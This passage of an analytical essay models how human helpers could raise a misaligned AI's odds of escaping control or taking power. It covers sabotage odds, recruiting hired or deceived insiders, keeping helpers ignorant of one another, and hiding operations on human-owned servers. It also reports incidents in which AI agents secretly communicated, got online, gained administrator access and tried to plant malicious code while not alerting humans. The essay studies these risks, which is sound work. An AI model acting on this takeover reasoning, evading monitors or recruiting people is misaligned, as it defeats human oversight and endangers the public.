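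An AI could coordinate helpers at different sites. Belgium coped with the loss of Doel 4 because most of its other power stations, and those of its neighbours, kept working. Sabotage at many places on the same day would be harder to absorb, but it would need a helper at each of them. Suppose a region has 1,000 important sites, each with fifty people who have the necessary access, and each person independently has a 0.1% chance of being willing to help. The chance that ten particular sites all have a helper is less than one in a trillion. But about 49 of the 1,000 sites would have at least one, so an AI that could find those people could choose its targets from the sites where they work.

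The result depends heavily on the 0.1% figure. If helpers were only as common as spies with divided loyalties, the same 50,000 people would produce about one helper in ten years, even with the tenfold correction for undetected cases. A coordinated attack would then be impossible unless the AI could do most of it without human help.

Every additional helper is also another person who might talk. If ten helpers each have a 10% chance of exposing the plan before the chosen date, through carelessness or a change of heart, the plan stays secret only 35% of the time. Better planning could lower that risk by keeping the helpers ignorant of one another. It could also avoid some of Aum's mistakes, such as ignoring its own test results. It would help less against helpers who lied about their progress, since an AI that can't observe the work directly has to rely on someone's account of it, unless it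 can demand photographs or measurements.

The AI would then have to overcome people's efforts to repair the damage. Maroochy's sewage clean-up took only days because workers, vehicles and electricity were available, and Electrabel could put hundreds of people to work on a single turbine. To turn a blackout into a lasting collapse, an AI would have to keep destroying things faster than people could replace them. A helper who had acted once might already be under arrest or locked out of the site, so the AI would need either a steady supply of new helpers or machines that it controlled itself.

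Contagious disease is the main exception, because an infection can spread without further work by the people who released it. Sarin and anthrax don't normally pass from person to person, so they harmed only the people the attackers exposed. With a contagious disease, one laboratory worker might in principle be enough. No known attacker has had a design that works outside the laboratory and a way to be confident of it without a long series of tests that colleagues could notice, so the AI would have to supply both. Results first shared in 2025 suggest that AI design was still far from making such tests unnecessary, since 269 of the 285 designs for bacterial viruses failed. Those viruses were also among the simplest known, with only about 5,400 letters of DNA.

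## How much a few helpers add to what the AI can do alone

A few helpers wouldn't make a weak AI dangerous, because it couldn't make good use of the hardware or laboratory they offered. A very strong AI could get the same things without them. If this is right, a few helpers could decide the outcome only when the AI's ability lies in between.

Suppose an AI must get past ten obstacles to take power and has the same chance, s, of getting past each one. If human helpers remove three of them, its chance of success rises from s^10 to s^7.

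| Chance of passing each obstacle (s) | Success alone | Success with helpers | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.7 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 8.2% | 5.4 |
| 90% | 35% | 48% | 13 |
| 99% | 90% | 93% | 3 |

Helpers multiply the weakest AI's chance of success by eight, but the result is still under 1%. They add more than five percentage points when s is between 69% and 98%, with a peak of 13 points when s is about 89%. At that value of s, the AI has a 30% chance of succeeding alone, so a company that stopped every helper would still be in serious danger.

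The example assumes that a sufficiently able AI could get past any obstacle by itself, which may be wrong for obstacles that require a person to do something physical. If one of the ten obstacles is of this kind, an AI with a 99% chance of getting past each of the other nine has no chance alone, but a 91% chance with a helper who always deals with the tenth. Helpers would then be more valuable to a more able AI, at least until it had robots.

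However, an AI that strong could presumably hire somebody for the tenth obstacle. A sympathizer then adds only their advantage over the best substitute. If a hired person succeeded 80% of the time and a sympathizer 95%, the AI's overall chance would be 73% with the hired person and 87% with the sympathizer.

### What AI agents did without help in July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how far AI agents got without a human helper. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate with each other and get online. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

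More than 1,000 agents were involved over several months, and about 700 of them followed a single agent in the attack on Hugging Face, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

A sympathizer would have added little to the break-in, because the agents didn't need anyone's consent to get through. But human mistakes gave them time. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and going online, yet the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know what this meant. Engineers rebuilt the affected service, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. An alert exposed them on 19 July. A sympathizer on the security team might have helped them stay hidden longer.

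The agents were trying to pass a test, not to take power, and OpenAI found that their efforts didn't improve their scores. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organization METR who helped investigate the incident, still found it alarming. In a passage quoted by NPR, she wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with incidents six months earlier. The takeover she has in mind would begin inside the AI company. An AI that stayed hidden there would have much less need for sympathizers, because the staff could pay for its chips and train its successors without knowing they were helping it.

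Security specialists tend to be calmer. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who sees the incidents so far as generally security incidents and thinks better security practices may be the most attainable place to start. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, warns in the same article that 10,000 agents working together will eventually find a way in. Better technical security will lower an AI's chance of escaping alone, but an employee with authorized access could still get around some of the new barriers, so each helper could become more valuable to the AI.

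Also in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but failed because it needed the consent of the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The attempt took place during a hacking challenge that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The attempt on the open-source project was the most serious of the 19.

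AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safety filters, so we can't infer from these results how often the models would do this in ordinary use. Mistakes in the set-up also led some agents to believe they could not solve the task legitimately. AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

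A maintainer who sympathized with the AI could have approved the code. In 2026, then, AI agents could already break into some computer systems without human help, but they were less reliable at persuading wary people. Helpers would add the most if they could give the needed approval themselves.

### How long the middle range could last

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's largely software tasks. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

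To apply this to the ten obstacles, suppose each one is a project of L hours and the AI is equally likely to fail in any hour of it. If H is the AI's time horizon, its chance of getting past one obstacle is

s = 0.5^(L/H)

Helpers add more than five points when s is between 69% and 98%. For s to rise across that range, H must grow about 18-fold, which is 4.2 doublings, or about 15 months at METR's rate.

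Real work may be harder for AI than METR's tasks. *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Under the same assumption about failure, the October results imply a time horizon of only three or four hours, which doubles about every seven and a half months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data like these that forecasts based on METR's measurements greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

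The table compares the two sets of figures on the assumption that each obstacle would take a skilled person a month, or 167 hours.

| Basis | Time horizon in late 2026 | Doubling time | Helpers begin to add five points | They stop adding five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | 27 hours | 3.6 months | After about 1 year | About 15 months later |
| OpenAI's research tasks | About 3 hours | 7.5 months | After about 4 years | About 2.5 years later |

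The figure of one month of skilled work per obstacle is a guess. If each obstacle took a year, the middle range would start later but last just as long. The calculation also leaves out defenders, who would react to what the AI did. An AI could improve its odds by making many attempts at once, but each failed attempt might reveal it.

Taking power would require good judgment as well as long hours of work, and AI models are weaker at judgment. In one of METR's tests, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plan to take over a country can't be checked against a known answer, so an AI might still struggle to make one long after it could handle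 month-long programming projects. A human helper with good political sense could help it more than another programmer.

AI might also shorten the middle range by speeding up its own development. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR concluded development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check this conclusion. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months presumably already reflects some of the help from AI. If the doubling time halved again, the 15 months would shrink to less than eight.

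Some people expect the danger much sooner than the table implies. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, thinks there is "a reasonable chance" that a disaster will kill very many people or somebody will overthrow the government within six months. Mother Jones calls this view an outlier even among people who work on AI safety, most of whom expect such extreme risks to be a few years away.

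If the middle range is short, a helper is less likely to come forward during it. If fifty people each have a 0.1% chance per year of helping, the chance that at least one does is 6% over 15 months and 12% over two and a half years. These figures could be too low if the AI recruits helpers, or if sympathizers are already waiting for an AI worth helping.

### People an AI could hire

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. It advertises more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries but has offered far less work than that number suggests. On 20 February it had 303 live listings and claimed 539,000 workers, or nearly 1,800 per listing, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). A reporter who tried the site that month earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

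Most of the employers also seem to be human. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* cites researcher Iman YeckehZaare's analysis of 779 listings, of which 676 were labeled as posted by a human and 72 as posted by an agent or bot. Nobody can verify the labels from public data. Four people who had signed up told the Spanish newspaper El País that no AI had given them a job.

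Accounts labelled as agents or bots tended to ask for more physical work or supervision than accounts labelled as human. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings from 31 May, nearly all on RentAHuman. Three-quarters of the listings from agent or bot accounts asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of those from accounts labelled as human.

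The jobs have mostly been harmless. The company's page at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, mentions collecting data for robotics companies and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. In Porto, someone earned €9 by walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. According to iProfesional, the listing gave no reason for the task. So an AI with a little money could get some errands done without explaining them, though not ones that require special access.

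Other companies use people to finish jobs that their AI assistants can't do reliably. Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, a Bulgarian article based on CNBC reporting, describes how the assistant company Duckbill divides tasks into smaller parts for human workers. A worker who sees only one part may not know what the whole job is for. Such services could make unwitting helpers easier to find, though the companies keep records and can refuse customers.

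A misaligned AI would gain much more by paying insiders than by relying on their sympathy. For every spy in Herbig's data who acted mainly out of divided loyalties, about three acted mainly for other reasons, most often money. If AI companies are similar, an AI that could pay might find several times as many willing insiders. An insider might even believe the buyer was a rival company and commit a serious theft without knowing that an AI was behind it.

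### Hired, deceived and threatened helpers compared with sympathizers

Nobody has measured how well different kinds of people serve a misaligned AI, so the table gives only rough judgments.

| Kind of helper | Reliability | Secrecy | Once the AI's aim is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | Good while the pay continues and the work seems ordinary | Weak, unless the work is plainly illegal | Most would probably quit, but a few might ask for more money |
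| Deceived | Good until the story stops making sense | Weak, because an honest person may ask a colleague for advice | Would probably stop and report it |
| Threatened | Does as little as possible | Strong while the fear lasts | Has even more reason to go to the police |
| Sympathizer | Tries hard, but may lack skill | Strong, except among trusted friends | Continues, unless the AI disappoints them |

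Deception may be enough when the AI needs only one decision. Levy and colleagues wrote five scenarios in which an AI persuades someone at an AI company to weaken control over AI, and the median expert considered four of them at least realistic. If misleading advice leads a chief executive to relax a safety rule, the AI already has what it needed, even if the executive regrets the decision a month later.

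A sympathizer's advantage over a deceived insider is greater over a long series of tasks. Suppose a deceived insider has a 20% chance of quitting or reporting the AI at each task, and a sympathizer has a 2% chance. Over ten tasks, the AI has an 11% chance of keeping the deceived insider and an 82% chance of keeping the sympathizer.

The AI can easily replace someone who runs errands, so it may not matter whether that person stays for ten tasks. Few people can access the weights, so replacing one of them is much harder, particularly if the previous one reported the AI. Sympathizers are therefore most valuable where few people have access and the work takes a long time.

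Human helpers are not perfectly loyal either. A successionist who hoped for a conscious and peaceful successor might desert an AI that planned to kill people, while a hired criminal might not care. Someone attached to one model could also lose interest if the escaped copy's personality changed as it trained itself. To keep such people, the AI might have to go on deceiving them about its aims, which would make some of them closer to unwitting helpers than to sympathizers.

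### Why a few helpers may not be enough

Taking over the world requires much more than escaping from a company or damaging a power station. Governments can cut the power to data centres, seize hardware and mobilize millions of people. In a country of 50 million workers, 1,000 secret helpers would be 0.002% of the workforce. Even if they all had important jobs, they couldn't also run the farms, ports and factories the economy depends on. The AI would need many of these too, because its chips use electricity and eventually fail.

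Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make a broader case against sudden takeover in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades because organizations took a long time to adopt them. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world, and argue that a very capable system can remain under control if people limit its permissions, monitor what it does and build in fail-safes. They also doubt that organizations would put an AI in charge of anything important before it had proved reliable in less important work.

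A helper could bypass that slow process by giving an AI, in one evening, access that an employer might have taken ten years to grant. But the helper can give away only their own access. Everyone else's permissions and fail-safes would still be in place, and colleagues could start repairing the damage the next morning. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that a handful of helpers could seize control of a country than against the claim that they could start an escape.

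They also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If so, an AI would have trouble recruiting enough helpers to make up for starting with so few. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues can't settle this, because the participants risked almost nothing.

Governments can't respond to a problem until they know about it. AISI stopped all the test runs within about an hour of its alert, but the agents had begun their unsanctioned activity three days earlier. OpenAI took 11 days to discover that its agents had re-established communication. Both organizations owned the machines they had to stop, but a government looking for an AI in several countries would need foreign cooperation. It might also hesitate to switch off data centres that hospitals and banks use. Helpers could add to the delay by insisting that the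 machines were theirs and were doing ordinary work.

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that an AI no cleverer than a person could still defeat humanity. He assumed that a developer would build such an AI around 2036. Using estimates by Cotra, he calculated that the hardware used to train it could run several hundred million copies for a year, equivalent to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. With so much labour of their own, the AIs would mainly need somewhere to operate safe from shutdown. Human allies could rent or buy property and servers in their own names, which would make the operation hard for the authorities to recognize. The AIs could then earn money, recruit more people and develop weapons and robots there, until attacking them became dangerous.

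This reply works better for AIs that companies already run in huge numbers than for a single escaped copy. The cluster of 64 chips discussed earlier might do the work of about 2,300 people. Growing to 300 million would take 17 doublings, or eight and a half years at one doubling every six months. If the AI somehow doubled its operation every month, it would need only 17 months, but it would then be using more than 8 million chips, too many for a few helpers to pass off as an ordinary business. Better software could reduce the number of chips. The AI might also become dangerous long before it had 300 million workers, for example if it developed a weapon that deterred governments from attacking it.

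Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would win a conflict with humanity. It could use people for physical work at first, then build its own machines and stop depending on the human economy. If they are right, a few helpers would only have to keep the AI running until it could make what it needed, so it wouldn't matter that they couldn't run a country.

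How plausible this is depends on how much work people would have to do before the AI could manage without them. Suppose each person involved has a 1% chance per month of exposing the project. If five people could finish the work in three months, they would have an 86% chance of keeping it secret. If it took fifty people three years, their chance would be far below one in a million. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find a quick way, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect experiments, construction and other people's resistance to slow it down.

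If the work did take only five people and three months, the AI would hardly need sympathizers, because it could probably hire or deceive five people for that long. Committed sympathizers would be much more useful to it in a three-year project, but that project would probably fail.
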